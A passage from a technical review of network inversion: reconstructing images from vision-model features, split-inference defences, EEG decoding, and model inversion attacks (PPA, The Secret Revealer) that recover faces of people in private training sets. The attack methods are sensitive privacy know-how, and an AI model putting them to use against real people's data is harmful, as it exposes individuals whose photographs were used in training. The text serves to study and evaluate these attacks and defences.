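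The inverter took as input the features just before a classifier's final pooling layer, which for ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers at each of 7 by 7 positions. Averaging over the positions first made the results much worse. For the transformer SwinV2, the reconstruction received the same label as the original in 81% of cases with the full grid and 23% with the average, while FID rose from 11.6 to 36.2. The classifier chooses a label using only the average, so the average must still contain the information that determines the label. The fall in matching labels must therefore come from the inverter making poor use of the averaged features.

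A reconstruction that gets the same label as the original image is weak evidence that the input was recovered. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the generator only a class name, classifiers assigned the intended label to 65–72% of its images. Reconstructions from ResNet-50's features matched the original's label less often, in 63% of cases.

Diffusion models usually have a guidance scale, which sets how strongly the output follows its condition. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) shows that closer alignment requires some minimum loss of realism, a trade-off much like the one Blau and Michaeli found. Neukirch and colleagues chose the scale that gave the best FID.

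*What Your Features Reveal* uses flow matching, which trains a network v to move points from a source to a target along straight lines:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, with v(z_t, t) ≈ z₁ − z₀.

Here z₁ is the code of the true image in a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. The attack, FIA-Flow, first predicts z₁ from the features. The prediction, z₀, decodes to a blurry picture, so a second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, moves z₀ towards the codes of real images in a single step. A loss based partly on LPIPS encourages sharp detail.

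For the last block of ResNet-50, adding the second stage made the images much more recognisable without making their pixels more accurate. The share of images a classifier recognised rose from 4.4% to 36.8%, and LPIPS improved from 0.643 to 0.397, while PSNR barely changed, from 20.36 dB to 20.31 dB.

Cutting the training set from 4,096 pairs to 128 lowered PSNR only to 19.01 dB and recognition to 27.7%. But the attack relies on more data than these pairs. The autoencoder and Stable Diffusion had already learned from a vast collection of images, so the attack needed the pairs mainly to learn how to translate features into codes.

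### Using the features twice

FIA-Flow predicts its starting point from the features but doesn't give them to the network that refines it. FeatInv supplies the features at every step but starts from unrelated noise. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, a study from November, use them for both:

1. A network predicts the mean μ of the image's code from the features, using squared error.
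2. Another network predicts how the true codes spread around μ, as a covariance matrix AAᵀ. Correlations between nearby positions matter because an edge of uncertain position affects several of them together. To keep A small, each value depends only on its own position and up to 12 neighbours.
3. A random draw z₀ = μ + Aε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, gives the starting point.
4. A flow network, which starts as a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and receives the features position by position, carries z₀ to the code of an image.
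5. The autoencoder decodes the result.

For y = x² = 1, the predicted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draw such as 0.3 isn't a possible input, but an exact flow moves every positive draw to +1 and every negative draw to −1, so its outputs are samples from the posterior. Following the flow in a single step would give 0, because the initial direction points to the average of the possible targets.

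The flow needs the features as input, as well as a good starting point. Without the features, the theory guarantees only that the outputs as a whole are distributed like real images, not that each output matches the features being inverted.

Perera and colleagues tested inversion methods on five networks. ConvNeXt and Swin are classifiers, DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP 2 and PE learned from images paired with text. The researchers rebuilt the earlier methods, trained them all on the same 68,410 ImageNet images, and tested them on 4,474 others. They also fine-tuned FIA-Flow's generator more fully than its developers had, which improved its results on all five networks. This is fairer than comparing published figures, although the researchers trained the competing methods as well as developing their own.

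The table gives the results for ConvNeXt. Feature distance here is cosine distance. The segmentation score measures how closely the object outlines that a separate model produces for the reconstruction match those it produces for the original.

| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Feature distance | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.86 dB | 0.201 | 6.44 | 0.054 | 62.7% |
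| FIA-Flow, five steps | 21.20 dB | 0.186 | 4.90 | 0.055 | 62.3% |
| FeatInv | 15.17 dB | 0.346 | 8.74 | 0.073 | 52.7% |
| New method | 20.78 dB | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 | 65.9% |

One-step FIA-Flow has the highest pixel accuracy, and the new method does better on every other measure in the table. The new method also has the best LPIPS, FID and segmentation score on the other four networks, though on SigLIP 2 its LPIPS is only 0.002 better than FIA-Flow's best. On Swin, FIA-Flow matches the features more closely. FeatInv scores highest on all five networks on MUSIQ, which rates an image's quality without comparing it to the original. FeatInv's images look good but often resemble the originals less closely.

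With a single step, the new method returns roughly the mean code and reaches a PSNR of 21.87 dB. The true conditional mean must do at least as well, so by the 3 dB rule an exact posterior sampler should reach about 18.9 dB or more. FeatInv is well below that, so sampling alone can't explain its pixel error. The new method's samples are only 1.1 dB below its one-step result. *PRISM* (2026), which derives the 3 dB loss for a related kind of generative model, shows that samples with too little variety lose less than 3 dB. Either the new method's samples vary less than the true posterior, or a better estimate of the mean would reach nearly 24 dB.

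Perera and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, again on ConvNeXt.

| Version | PSNR | LPIPS | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.78 dB | 0.171 | 65.9% |
| Start from unrelated noise | 19.80 dB | 0.197 | 61.4% |
| Start from the mean alone | 21.24 dB | 0.262 | 44.4% |
| Start from the mean plus equal noise everywhere | 20.87 dB | 0.175 | 63.2% |
| Predicted noise without correlations | 20.81 dB | 0.176 | 63.4% |
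| No features in the flow | 20.42 dB | 0.212 | 56.7% |
| ControlNet to supply the features | 20.73 dB | 0.179 | 63.9% |

Starting from the mean alone gave the best PSNR and the worst LPIPS, as expected from the trade-off. The largest gains came from adding some noise to the mean and from giving the flow the features as input. Predicting the uncertainty of each value separately was no better than using one noise level everywhere, and adding the correlations improved LPIPS by only 0.004 over the single noise level. The mean plus equal noise is therefore a reasonable starting point for an inverter.

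The new method calls its flow network 20 times per image. With a single call, its LPIPS was 0.421, far worse than FIA-Flow's 0.201. Training a second flow network on the first one's results reduced the single-call LPIPS to 0.184 but increased the training time from 56 to 111 hours on an A100 GPU.

### What this means for split inference

Developers of split inference often assume that it protects the user's image because only features leave the device. Perera and colleagues altered ConvNeXt's features before sending them, either with DISCO, a defence that suppresses some channels, or with heavy JPEG compression, which is used only to save bandwidth. They trained and tested the inverters on the altered features.

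| Features sent | Change in ConvNeXt's accuracy | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 20.78 dB | 0.171 | 4.19 | 65.9% |
| With DISCO | −2.0 points | 18.68 dB | 0.227 | 5.61 | 60.2% |
| With heavy JPEG compression | −0.8 points | 16.78 dB | 0.353 | 10.28 | 37.7% |

DISCO gave little protection at this setting. *What Your Features Reveal* reports a similar result for an early layer of ResNet-50, where DISCO lowered the share of recognisable reconstructions from 71.3% to 59.0%, and a defence that adds noise lowered it to 62.2%. Compression removed much more of the picture than DISCO did and reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy by less. One setting of each isn't enough to establish that compression is the better defence, but a proposed defence should at least outperform it.

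The new method beat the best earlier method by 0.71 in FID on the original features and by 9.28 on the compressed ones, while its lead in LPIPS shrank slightly. A strong generator can keep producing realistic pictures as the features lose information, so realism is a poor measure of how much a defence has removed.

These results apply to an attacker who can obtain pairs of images and their features from the defended system. A server operator, or anyone with the same software as the device, could probably get them. Sending features instead of images should therefore not count as privacy protection by itself.

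Perera and colleagues also see inversion as useful. An operator could view the scene that triggered a camera's alert, or the server could run new vision models on reconstructed images without changing the device. The segmentation scores support the second use for rough analysis. The first use is riskier because the operator may act on a generated detail that was not in the original scene.

### When a trained inverter works

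An inverter must be trained on pairs of images and features from the same network and layer that it will invert. Anyone who can run the network can make these pairs from their own photographs, but intercepting features without access to the network is not enough. Each new layer also requires new training, which took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for FeatInv.

The methods of Perera and of Neukirch also rely on features that keep the image's spatial layout, so that a feature at the top left describes the top left of the picture. Most layers in convolutional networks and vision transformers keep this layout, but pooled features and logits do not. Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverters can use logits, but the results are much blurrier.

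Finally, the inverter's training images have to resemble the ones to be recovered. In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) inverted the class scores of a network that recognises 530 people. An inverter trained on the faces of other celebrities produced recognisable reconstructions, while one trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles did poorly. The resemblance need not be close, since an inverter trained on only five of the ten digits could reconstruct the other five fairly well.

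FIA-Flow, trained on ImageNet, also worked on the everyday photographs in MS COCO, where a detector's results on the reconstructions matched its results on the originals for 69% of objects. FeatInv, also trained on ImageNet, preserved the content of artistic images but reproduced their style less faithfully. Perera and colleagues leave specialised images, such as medical scans, to future work. Someone with only a few images to invert can avoid training a new inverter for every layer by searching within a pretrained generator.

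## Searching within a pretrained generative model

A pretrained image generator can serve as the prior, so there is no need to train an inverter on pairs of images and features. The search then covers only images that the generator can produce, or strongly favours those to which the generator assigns high probability. This requires the generator, the network being inverted, and gradients through both.

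### Searching over a GAN's latent code

A GAN (generative adversarial network) contains a generator G that turns a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, into an image. To invert a network with it, one replaces the pixels x by G(z) and minimises

‖Φ(G(z)) − Φ₀‖² + λ‖z‖²

over z. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the mismatch through Φ and then through G, and both sets of weights stay fixed. The entries of z are usually independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 during the GAN's training, so −log p(z) is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. By the earlier derivation, λ is then the noise variance assumed for the features.

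Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, used this objective to recover images from a small number of linear measurements, y = Ax + noise. Network inversion replaces the matrix A with Φ. Their face generator turned 100 latent numbers into a 64 by 64 colour image (12,288 numbers), so the search had about 123 times fewer unknowns than a search over pixel values.

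Suppose the target layer has 1,000 features. A search over pixels leaves at least 11,288 directions free, while a search over z has 1,000 equations in only 100 unknowns. Ambiguity is therefore still possible but no longer inevitable. If the generator can vary the lighting and the features don't depend on it, the penalty and the starting code determine the lighting in the reconstruction.

The penalty stops z from growing too long but can make it too short, because the penalty is lowest at z = 0, while a random code with 100 entries almost always has a length close to √100 = 10. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, instead fix the length of z at the square root of its number of entries. In their tests, this changed PSNR by about 0.1 dB at most. They gained more, up to 0.8 dB, by withholding some of the measurements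 from the search and using them to decide when to stop.

### Images outside the generator's range

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can produce. A real photograph is hardly ever exactly in the range, and its distance from the nearest image in the range is called the range error.

For the earlier network y = x₁ + x₂, take the generator G(z) = (z, 3z) and let the true input be (1, 1), which gives an output of 2. An unpenalised search finds z = 0.5 and returns (0.5, 1.5). This point matches the output exactly, but the closest point to the true input that the generator can produce is (0.4, 1.2). The feature distance can therefore be zero even when there is range error.

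Bora and colleagues prove a bound for random Gaussian measurements and a ReLU generator. If there are enough measurements, roughly in proportion to the length of z times the generator's depth, then with high probability

‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6 · (range error) + 3 · ‖noise‖ + 2ε,

where ẑ is the code the search returns and ε is how far its mismatch lies above the lowest possible one. The proof requires different images in the range to have clearly different measurements:

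‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for some γ > 0 and all x₁, x₂ in the range.

Random measurements satisfy this condition with high probability. A classifier's late features probably do not, because training favors features that stay the same when a dog moves or the light changes, and a good generator can produce both versions of the image.

In their experiments, range error was the largest part of the total. With every pixel of a face, the search still had a squared error per pixel of 0.020, compared with 0.028 with only 500 measurements. On handwritten digits, 25 measurements worked as well with the generator as 400 did with Lasso, a standard method that assumes most pixels are zero. But the generator's results stopped improving after 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook them after about 500. A restricted generator is most useful when the features contain little information, but it prevents the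 search from using all the information in richer features.

### Poor local solutions

The latent search can also stop at a code where every small change increases the mismatch, even though a distant code would fit much better, so the result depends on the starting point. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Optimization for Amortized Inverse Problems* and replace the difficult search with a sequence of easier ones. Bora and colleagues used the simpler remedy of restarting, running ten searches per digit and two per face and keeping the result with the lowest mismatch.

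A large final mismatch may come from range error or from a poor local solution. One can tell them apart by generating an image from a known code, computing its features and trying to recover the image from them. This image has zero range error, so any failure to match its features comes from the search. Bora and colleagues recovered such images almost perfectly from few measurements. The search is probably harder with deep features than with random linear measurements, so the test is worth repeating for each layer.

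### Searching intermediate layers

To reduce range error, Daras, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediate Layer Optimization for Inverse Problems using Deep Generative Models*, let the search change the generator's hidden features as well as its input. With the generator split into an early part g₀ and a late part g₁, the method works as follows:

1. Search over z as before, and compute the hidden features h = g₀(z).
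2. Look for a change p to these features that reduces the mismatch of g₁(h + p), while keeping the sum of the absolute values of p below a small limit.
3. Repeat at later layers if necessary, and return the final image.

The hidden layer has more numbers than z, so g₁ can produce images that G cannot. The limit on p keeps the search close to what the generator would normally compute, and Daras and colleagues show that a small limit improves the theoretical error bound. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) reports that Daras and colleagues' published code stops the search early instead of imposing the limit.

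The extra freedom weakens the prior. *Score-Guided Intermediate Layer Optimization* (2022) points out that the method treats all permitted changes as equally likely, and reports artefacts and unnatural colours. It proposes training another model on the hidden features, which restores the prior but gives up the advantage of needing no training.

*Bayesian Image Reconstruction using Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports experiments with StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN that normally feeds the same vector to each of its 18 layers. Enlarged pictures improved when the search could choose a separate vector for each layer and no longer adjusted the generator's noise inputs. In pictures with a missing region, the same changes improved the visible part but made the filled-in part less realistic. Features from a late layer of the network being inverted leave much more of the picture undetermined than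 a missing region does, so most of the reconstruction could lose realism in the same way.

The method also cannot correct an error that does not change the features. In the example with G(z) = (z, 3z), the mismatch is already zero at (0.5, 1.5), so it does not guide a search over intermediate layers towards (1, 1).

### Guiding a diffusion model

With a diffusion model, inversion can influence every denoising step. Let x₀ be a clean image and x_t a noisy version of it at step t. The model provides the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable most quickly. To sample images with the target features, one needs the score of the posterior instead. Bayes' rule gives

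log p_t(x_t | Φ₀) = log p_t(x_t) + log p_t(Φ₀ | x_t) − log p(Φ₀).

The last term does not depend on x_t, so it disappears from the gradient:

∇ log p_t(x_t | Φ₀) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(Φ₀ | x_t).

The pretrained model supplies the first gradient on the right. If the image is clean and the noise in the features is Gaussian, the second is −∇‖Φ(x₀) − Φ₀‖²/2σ², the same gradient that a pixel search follows.

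At a noisy step, however, many clean images could lie behind x_t, and the probability of the features is an average over all of them:

p_t(Φ₀ | x_t) = ∫ p(Φ₀ | x₀) p(x₀ | x_t) dx₀.

Liu, Pang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Posterior-Dynamics Framework for Imaging Inverse Problems with Pretrained Diffusion Priors* that this average is generally unavailable. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a common method, replaces it with the probability of the features given a single image, x̂₀, which is the model's prediction of the average clean image given x_t.

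The earlier example y = x² = 1, with −1 and +1 equally likely, shows the resulting error. Both values fit, so the exact gradient of log p_t(y | x_t) is zero at every noisy state. If the added noise has variance 1 and x_t = 0.5, the average clean value is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46, whose square is about 0.21 instead of 1. The approximate gradient therefore pushes x_t away from zero, although no correction is needed. The error shrinks as the noise falls and fewer clean images remain possible.

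Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, a November study of brain decoding, use a version of guidance that one can apply to other differentiable networks:

1. Start from pure Gaussian noise.
2. Have the frozen diffusion model predict the clean image x̂₀, together with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next, slightly less noisy state.
3. Blend the prediction with the current state, u = ρx̂₀ + (1 − ρ)x_t. The weight ρ is close to 1 at the noisy start and falls towards 0 as x_t itself becomes clean.
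4. Take 64 random crops of u, compute their features and average their distances from the target. Add small penalties for total variation and for pixel values outside the allowed range.
5. Compute the gradient of this loss L with respect to x_t, through both the vision network and the diffusion model.
6. Shift the mean to μ − Σ∇L, and draw the next state from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance Σ.
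7. Repeat from step 2, for 1,000 steps in all.

The distance in step 4 is half the squared angle between the two feature vectors. Its weight is 1,000, compared with 150 for total variation and 50 for the range penalty, and controls how strongly the features influence the image.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Anchored Inertial Proposals with Objective Verification for Diffusion-Prior Inverse Problems* that a large guidance correction may improve the match at one step but disrupt later denoising. Their method modifies the predicted clean image to fit the measurements while penalizing large changes. It accepts the change only if the combined loss falls, then adds fresh noise and continues. They tested it on image restoration, but it requires only a differentiable measurement, which most vision networks provide.

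### The same features under three priors

Li and colleagues used existing EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from people looking at photographs. Their system predicts from the EEG the features that four pretrained vision networks would compute for each photograph. To see what these features contain, the team inverted them in three ways, each producing 256-by-256-pixel pictures.

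| Prior | What the search changes | What it minimises | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pixels, starting from random values | Cosine distance on random crops | 2,500 |
| Deep image prior | Weights of an untrained generator | Cosine distance on the whole image | 3,000 |
| Guided diffusion | Mean of each denoising step | Squared angle on 64 crops, plus total variation and range penalties | 1,000 |

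The deep image prior favors smooth images because of its architecture, and the diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, adds knowledge of what photographs and objects look like. Stronger priors made the pictures more plausible but could change the object's identity, pose or layout. Some errors in the predicted features remained visible with every prior. For example, the reconstructions of a dalmatian had stripes where the dog has spots. ImageNet contains many photographs of spotted dalmatians, so the stripes most likely came from the features.

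Inversions with the deep image prior also differed between the vision networks. OpenCLIP features mainly produced object parts, DFN and MAE features produced colour and texture, and DINOv2 features produced contours. A more realistic prior can hide such differences by completing every picture, so a weaker prior may be more useful for comparing networks.

This comparison is a useful illustration but weak evidence about typical accuracy. It shows four photographs and one person's EEG, averaged over 80 viewings. Li and colleagues started with eight photographs that their system had already identified correctly, then chose four based on how well the photographs could be reconstructed from a separate network's features. The three methods also differ in their losses and use of crops, so the prior does not account for every difference.

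They tested their main reconstruction method on ten people and 200 photographs. It predicts a rough picture from the EEG, then a pretrained diffusion model refines the picture using predicted features. Without refinement, the pixels had a correlation of 0.34 with the original, but the reconstruction's CLIP features matched the original better than another photograph only 51% of the time, about chance. With three refinement steps, the pixel correlation fell to 0.28 and the CLIP match rate rose to 83%. Shuffling the predictions between photographs lowered that rate to 49%, so the success depended on the EEG and not just on the generator. Shuffling lowered SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, only from 0.45 to 0.40, so a reconstruction of the wrong photograph can get most of the same SSIM score.

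*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on reconstructing imagined pictures, warns that strong priors are most likely to produce plausible but false reconstructions when people only imagine a picture. It also warns that good results on seen images do not guarantee good results on imagined ones.

### When a mismatched prior is good enough

In January 2026, Jia and colleagues reported that a diffusion model trained on bedrooms can restore damaged photographs of faces. They treated the entire denoising process as a generator G and searched for the starting noise z that minimised ‖A(G(z)) − y‖², where A applies the damage and y is the damaged photograph. Each gradient has to pass through every denoising step, so they used only three steps, although this made the samples blurry and crude. The noise z has as many numbers as the photograph, unlike a GAN's short code, so the size of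 z does not confine the search to bedrooms.

The table gives PSNR and LPIPS for faces. The 1,000-step model used DPS, and the other two used the search over starting noise.

| Task | 1,000 steps, trained on faces | 3 steps, trained on faces | 3 steps, trained on bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in 70% of pixels, removed at random | 31.98 dB, 0.14 | 33.78 dB, 0.15 | 32.76 dB, 0.17 |
| Undoing a Gaussian blur | 27.55 dB, 0.19 | 29.98 dB, 0.21 | 27.97 dB, 0.27 |
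| Undoing a nonlinear blur | 24.88 dB, 0.26 | 25.21 dB, 0.27 | 24.59 dB, 0.39 |

By PSNR, the bedroom model matches or beats the full face model on two tasks and comes close on the third. Its LPIPS is worse on all three, and much worse on the nonlinear blur, so it recovers pixel values better than natural detail. Part of its success comes from the search method, since when both models were used with DPS, the bedroom model's PSNR on the nonlinear blur was 23.57 dB, compared with 24.88 dB for the face model.

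Jia and colleagues explain the results partly by local structure. In samples from the three-step models, pixels eight positions apart had a correlation of 0.78 for faces and 0.76 for bedrooms, so either model can help fill small gaps between known pixels. An untrained network reached only 29.09 dB on the missing pixels, so training on any photographs helped. A mismatched prior reduced accuracy more outside photography. For simulated black-hole images, a prior from another physical problem lowered the search's PSNR by 4 dB.

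The rest of the explanation is that enough measurements can outweigh the prior. Suppose that the prior gives two candidate images the probabilities w₁ and w₂, and image 1 fits the observation better. In a simplified version of their model, the posterior odds in favour of image 2 are

(w₂/w₁) · e^(−mδ),

where m is the number of measurements and δ is the average advantage of image 1 per measurement, in squared error divided by twice the noise variance. Let the prior favour the wrong image by a million to one, and let δ be 0.001. With 70% of a 256 by 256 colour picture missing, m is about 59,000, and the odds for the wrong image fall to about 10⁻²⁰. Enlarging a picture of 16 by 16 pixels sixteenfold provides only 768 measurements, and the odds for the wrong image are still about 460,000 to one.

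The value of δ matters as much as the number of measurements. Jia and colleagues used the three-step face model to restore photographs of churches. PSNR was 23.56 dB with 70% of the pixels missing at random, but only 15.35 dB with a single missing square covering 36% of the picture, even though more than twice as many pixels were known. Pixels outside the square carry little information about its contents, so images that differ only inside it have a δ of zero. The model filled the square with something resembling a face. Heavy noise also lowers δ. At the highest noise level Jia and colleagues tested on faces, the full face model reached 22.42 dB and a mismatched three-step model reached 16.88 dB.

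### Why late-layer features are different

Inverting late-layer features is more like filling in the missing square than the scattered missing pixels. AlexNet's logits provide 1,000 numbers and ResNet-50's pooled features 2,048, not far above the 768 in the enlargement task. More importantly, δ is zero for any two images with the same features, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many features the layer has.

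Late features also lack the local information that helped the bedroom model. A known pixel constrains its neighbours, while a pooled feature describes the whole picture. ResNet-50 has 100,352 features before pooling, but they may constrain a picture less well than 100,352 pixels would, because many of them may respond to the same content and ignore the same changes.

Early layers are closer to the favourable case, since simple penalties were enough to reconstruct images almost exactly from AlexNet's first few layers. A mismatched generator may well be adequate there. Jia and colleagues tested restoration tasks, not classifier features, so it remains unknown how deep a layer can be before the choice of generator changes the reconstruction's content.

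## Recovering private training data from a classifier

A class label is the least informative target in network inversion. A face classifier trained on 530 people assigns every face one of 530 names, so the label alone carries about nine bits. If its answers to strangers were evenly spread, about 1,900 faces in a million would receive any particular name. But in a model inversion attack, the attacker can learn more about the people in the training set than a single label reveals, because the attacker usually has the network's weights, or can at least query it many times, and training fitted those weights to the private photographs.

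### From small models to deep ones

According to *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), the first model inversion attack targeted a linear model that predicts drug doses. It looked for the genetic markers that were most probable given the model's response and other available information. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to models that reveal confidence values, such as softmax probabilities. Its attack recovered recognisable images of a person using only their name and access to a face recognition model, by adjusting pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name.

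A linear classifier shows why this can work on small models. Its score for class c is w_c·x plus a constant. If training starts from zero weights and uses cross-entropy, the final weights are

w_c = η Σ (y_c − p_c) x,

summed over every training image x at every step. Here y_c is 1 for images of person c and 0 for all others, and p_c is the model's probability for c at that step. Photographs of the person enter with positive weights and everyone else's with negative ones. The gradient of the score is w_c at every input, so a search from a blank image draws w_c itself, which is roughly the person's average face minus other people's.

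In a deep network, the gradient changes from one input to the next and need not resemble a face. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes the unrealistic results of searching over pixels to the small share of pixel space that natural images occupy. Natural images lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and the search easily leaves it.

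*The Secret Revealer* (2019) solved this problem with a GAN. The attacker first trains the GAN on public images of people who are not in the private dataset. As in the previous section, the attacker then searches for a latent code that generates a face the private classifier assigns to the chosen person, while penalizing unrealistic images. The attack inverted deep networks with high success rates. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes that it still beat earlier attacks by a large margin when the public and private faces came from different collections.

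Later attacks kept this plan and improved its parts. The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) of 2022, now the standard test for defences, uses a ready-made StyleGAN2 generator. It keeps the random codes that give the highest confidence for the target, improves them by gradient descent, and returns the faces for which the classifier's confidence stays high under random transformations. It also replaces cross-entropy, because that loss's derivative with respect to the target's logit, p_c − 1, approaches 0 as the confidence p_c approaches 1. The IF-GMI attack also searches the generator's hidden features. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) added an objective that rewards variety as well as accuracy.

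In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that simple countermeasures, such as rounding the confidence values, could prevent attacks like theirs with almost no loss of utility. That conclusion no longer holds, because a later attack described in *Robust Privacy* (2026) needs only labels. It makes small changes to an image and tracks when the label flips. *Robust Privacy* proposes hiding those flips by returning the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each query, but someone who has the original weights can bypass this protection.

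### A typical face or an actual photograph

These attacks are designed to reconstruct a typical member of a class. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if an independent classifier recognises the intended person in it, even if it doesn't match any training photograph. Such a reconstruction is a privacy breach when each class is one person, but it reveals little about anyone when the class is, for example, a dog breed.

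This distinction helps explain why differential privacy did not stop the attack. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can change the model, but features shared by many photographs of one person can still shape the weights. *The Secret Revealer* found standard differential privacy "of little avail", and *The State of AI Ethics Report* adds that a stricter guarantee made no difference to recovery on MNIST.

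Recovering a particular training image is harder. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests an attack on the messages that its label-checking method produces for individual training images. The reconstructions looked typical of their class and had a PSNR of 12.4 dB, slightly below the 12.6 dB obtained by returning the average image of the class. PSNR favours averages, but the comparison gives no evidence that the attack recovered more about an image than its class.

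*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines attempts to recover training examples from a network's weights alone. After very long training, the weights of some networks approximately satisfy equations that involve the training examples, so an attacker can search for examples that fit. In one test, a network with 1,000 hidden units learned from points on a sphere of radius 1. Reconstructions became much worse as the radius of the attacker's starting guesses increased, which represented weaker knowledge of the data. Shifting the training data by an amount the attacker did not know had a similar effect.

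Training is therefore also many-to-one, since different datasets can satisfy the same equations. This offers real protection against an attacker who knows nothing about the data, but most attackers at least know they are looking for faces with pixel values in a fixed range.

### What the generator does to the gradient

Peng and colleagues asked why searching a generator works when the classifier's pixel gradients look like noise. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to its latent code. A gradient step on the code changes the picture by approximately

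−η JJᵀ ∇ₓL,

where L is the classification loss. This has the same form as the preconditioned search described earlier. Any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot follow disappears, and what remains changes one plausible face into another.

They measured how much of the gradient survives with an alignment score,

‖P∇ₓL‖ / ‖∇ₓL‖,

where P projects onto the directions available on the manifold. A random vector scores about √(k/d) for a manifold of k dimensions among d pixel values. During training, Peng and colleagues estimated the manifold with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which normally reduces a 64 by 64 colour picture to 256 numbers. That gives √(256/12,288), or about 0.14, for a random vector. Two ordinary face classifiers scored only about 0.15 and 0.18. At 0.18, just 3% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold.

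If better-aligned gradients are more useful to an attacker, increasing alignment should increase leakage. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with a reward for alignment and attacked several versions of it.

| Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary training) | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

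Nearly doubling the score raised attack success by only three points, and increasing it further brought success below the starting level. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to lost accuracy. That explanation is plausible, but the results still give their hypothesis only modest support. Their improved attack, which averages the gradient over 50 slightly transformed copies of each face, is more convincing in practice. It raised success against a ResNet-18 from 81.5% to 93.8% on FaceScrub, a collection of 530 celebrities' faces, and took about 1.6 times as long to run.

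In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) later tested the score on 48 models. Models with higher alignment tended to leak more, but the relationship was weak. On models not used to fit it, the pseudo-R² was only 0.085, where 1 is a perfect fit. The geometry explains how a generator helps the search, but the score poorly predicts which classifiers are safe.

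### Does less information mean less leakage?

Many defences try to protect training data by reducing what a network retains about its inputs. MID penalises an estimate of the mutual information between images and features. BiDO penalises HSIC, another measure of statistical dependence, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private data. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) uses three experiments on face classifiers to challenge the idea that this reduction is what protects the data.

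In a ResNet-152, TL-DMI cut PPA's success rate from 88.2% to 19.0% while leaving HSIC, measured after each of the four main blocks, almost unchanged. After BiDO was retuned until HSIC in the first three blocks fell from about 74 to between 1 and 9, PPA still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

This is good evidence against using HSIC to measure privacy, but weaker evidence about information itself. In the retuned network, HSIC rose from 9.3 after the third block to 71.8 after the fourth. The fourth block's only input is the third block's output, so its output cannot contain more information about the image than the third's does. HSIC must therefore measure something else, such as how easily the dependence can be detected.

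In the second experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The network memorised 99.6% of the shuffled labels, but the attack's reconstructions were far from the training faces. They conclude that memorisation does not cause leakage. However, each shuffled class contained a mixture of people, so there was no typical face for this attack to recover. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that aim to recover individual photographs.

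For the third, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training image, leaving about 1,100 per image. The classifier still reached 91.0% accuracy, and PPA succeeded 59.2% of the time. It succeeded 63.4% of the time against an undefended network with similar accuracy, obtained by stopping training early. The classifier never received the deleted pixels, so their values in the reconstructions must have come from the generator, guided by the few pixels that remained. The attack can therefore still reveal a person when most of each photograph is deleted, but the experiment does not show that it recovered the deleted pixels themselves.

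Torp and colleagues also point out that those pixels would count as perfectly private under some theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees cover unbiased estimators, whereas an attacker with a face generator uses a strong prior and deliberately biases the reconstruction towards plausible faces.

### Non-robust features

Torp and colleagues offer an explanation based on non-robust features, which are patterns that help classify new images but that people can't see and tiny perturbations easily change. A classifier that relies on them can recognise a person without storing much that looks like a face.

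The study compared 18 models, either undefended or trained with one of the defenses MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. A formula based on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under three sizes of adversarial perturbation predicted attack success with a pseudo-R² of 0.952. The fit is close, but 18 models provide little data for testing a formula with four predictors.

To test causation, they trained networks to prefer non-robust features. Their method, AT-AT, minimises

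L(x, y) + λL(x + δ, y′),

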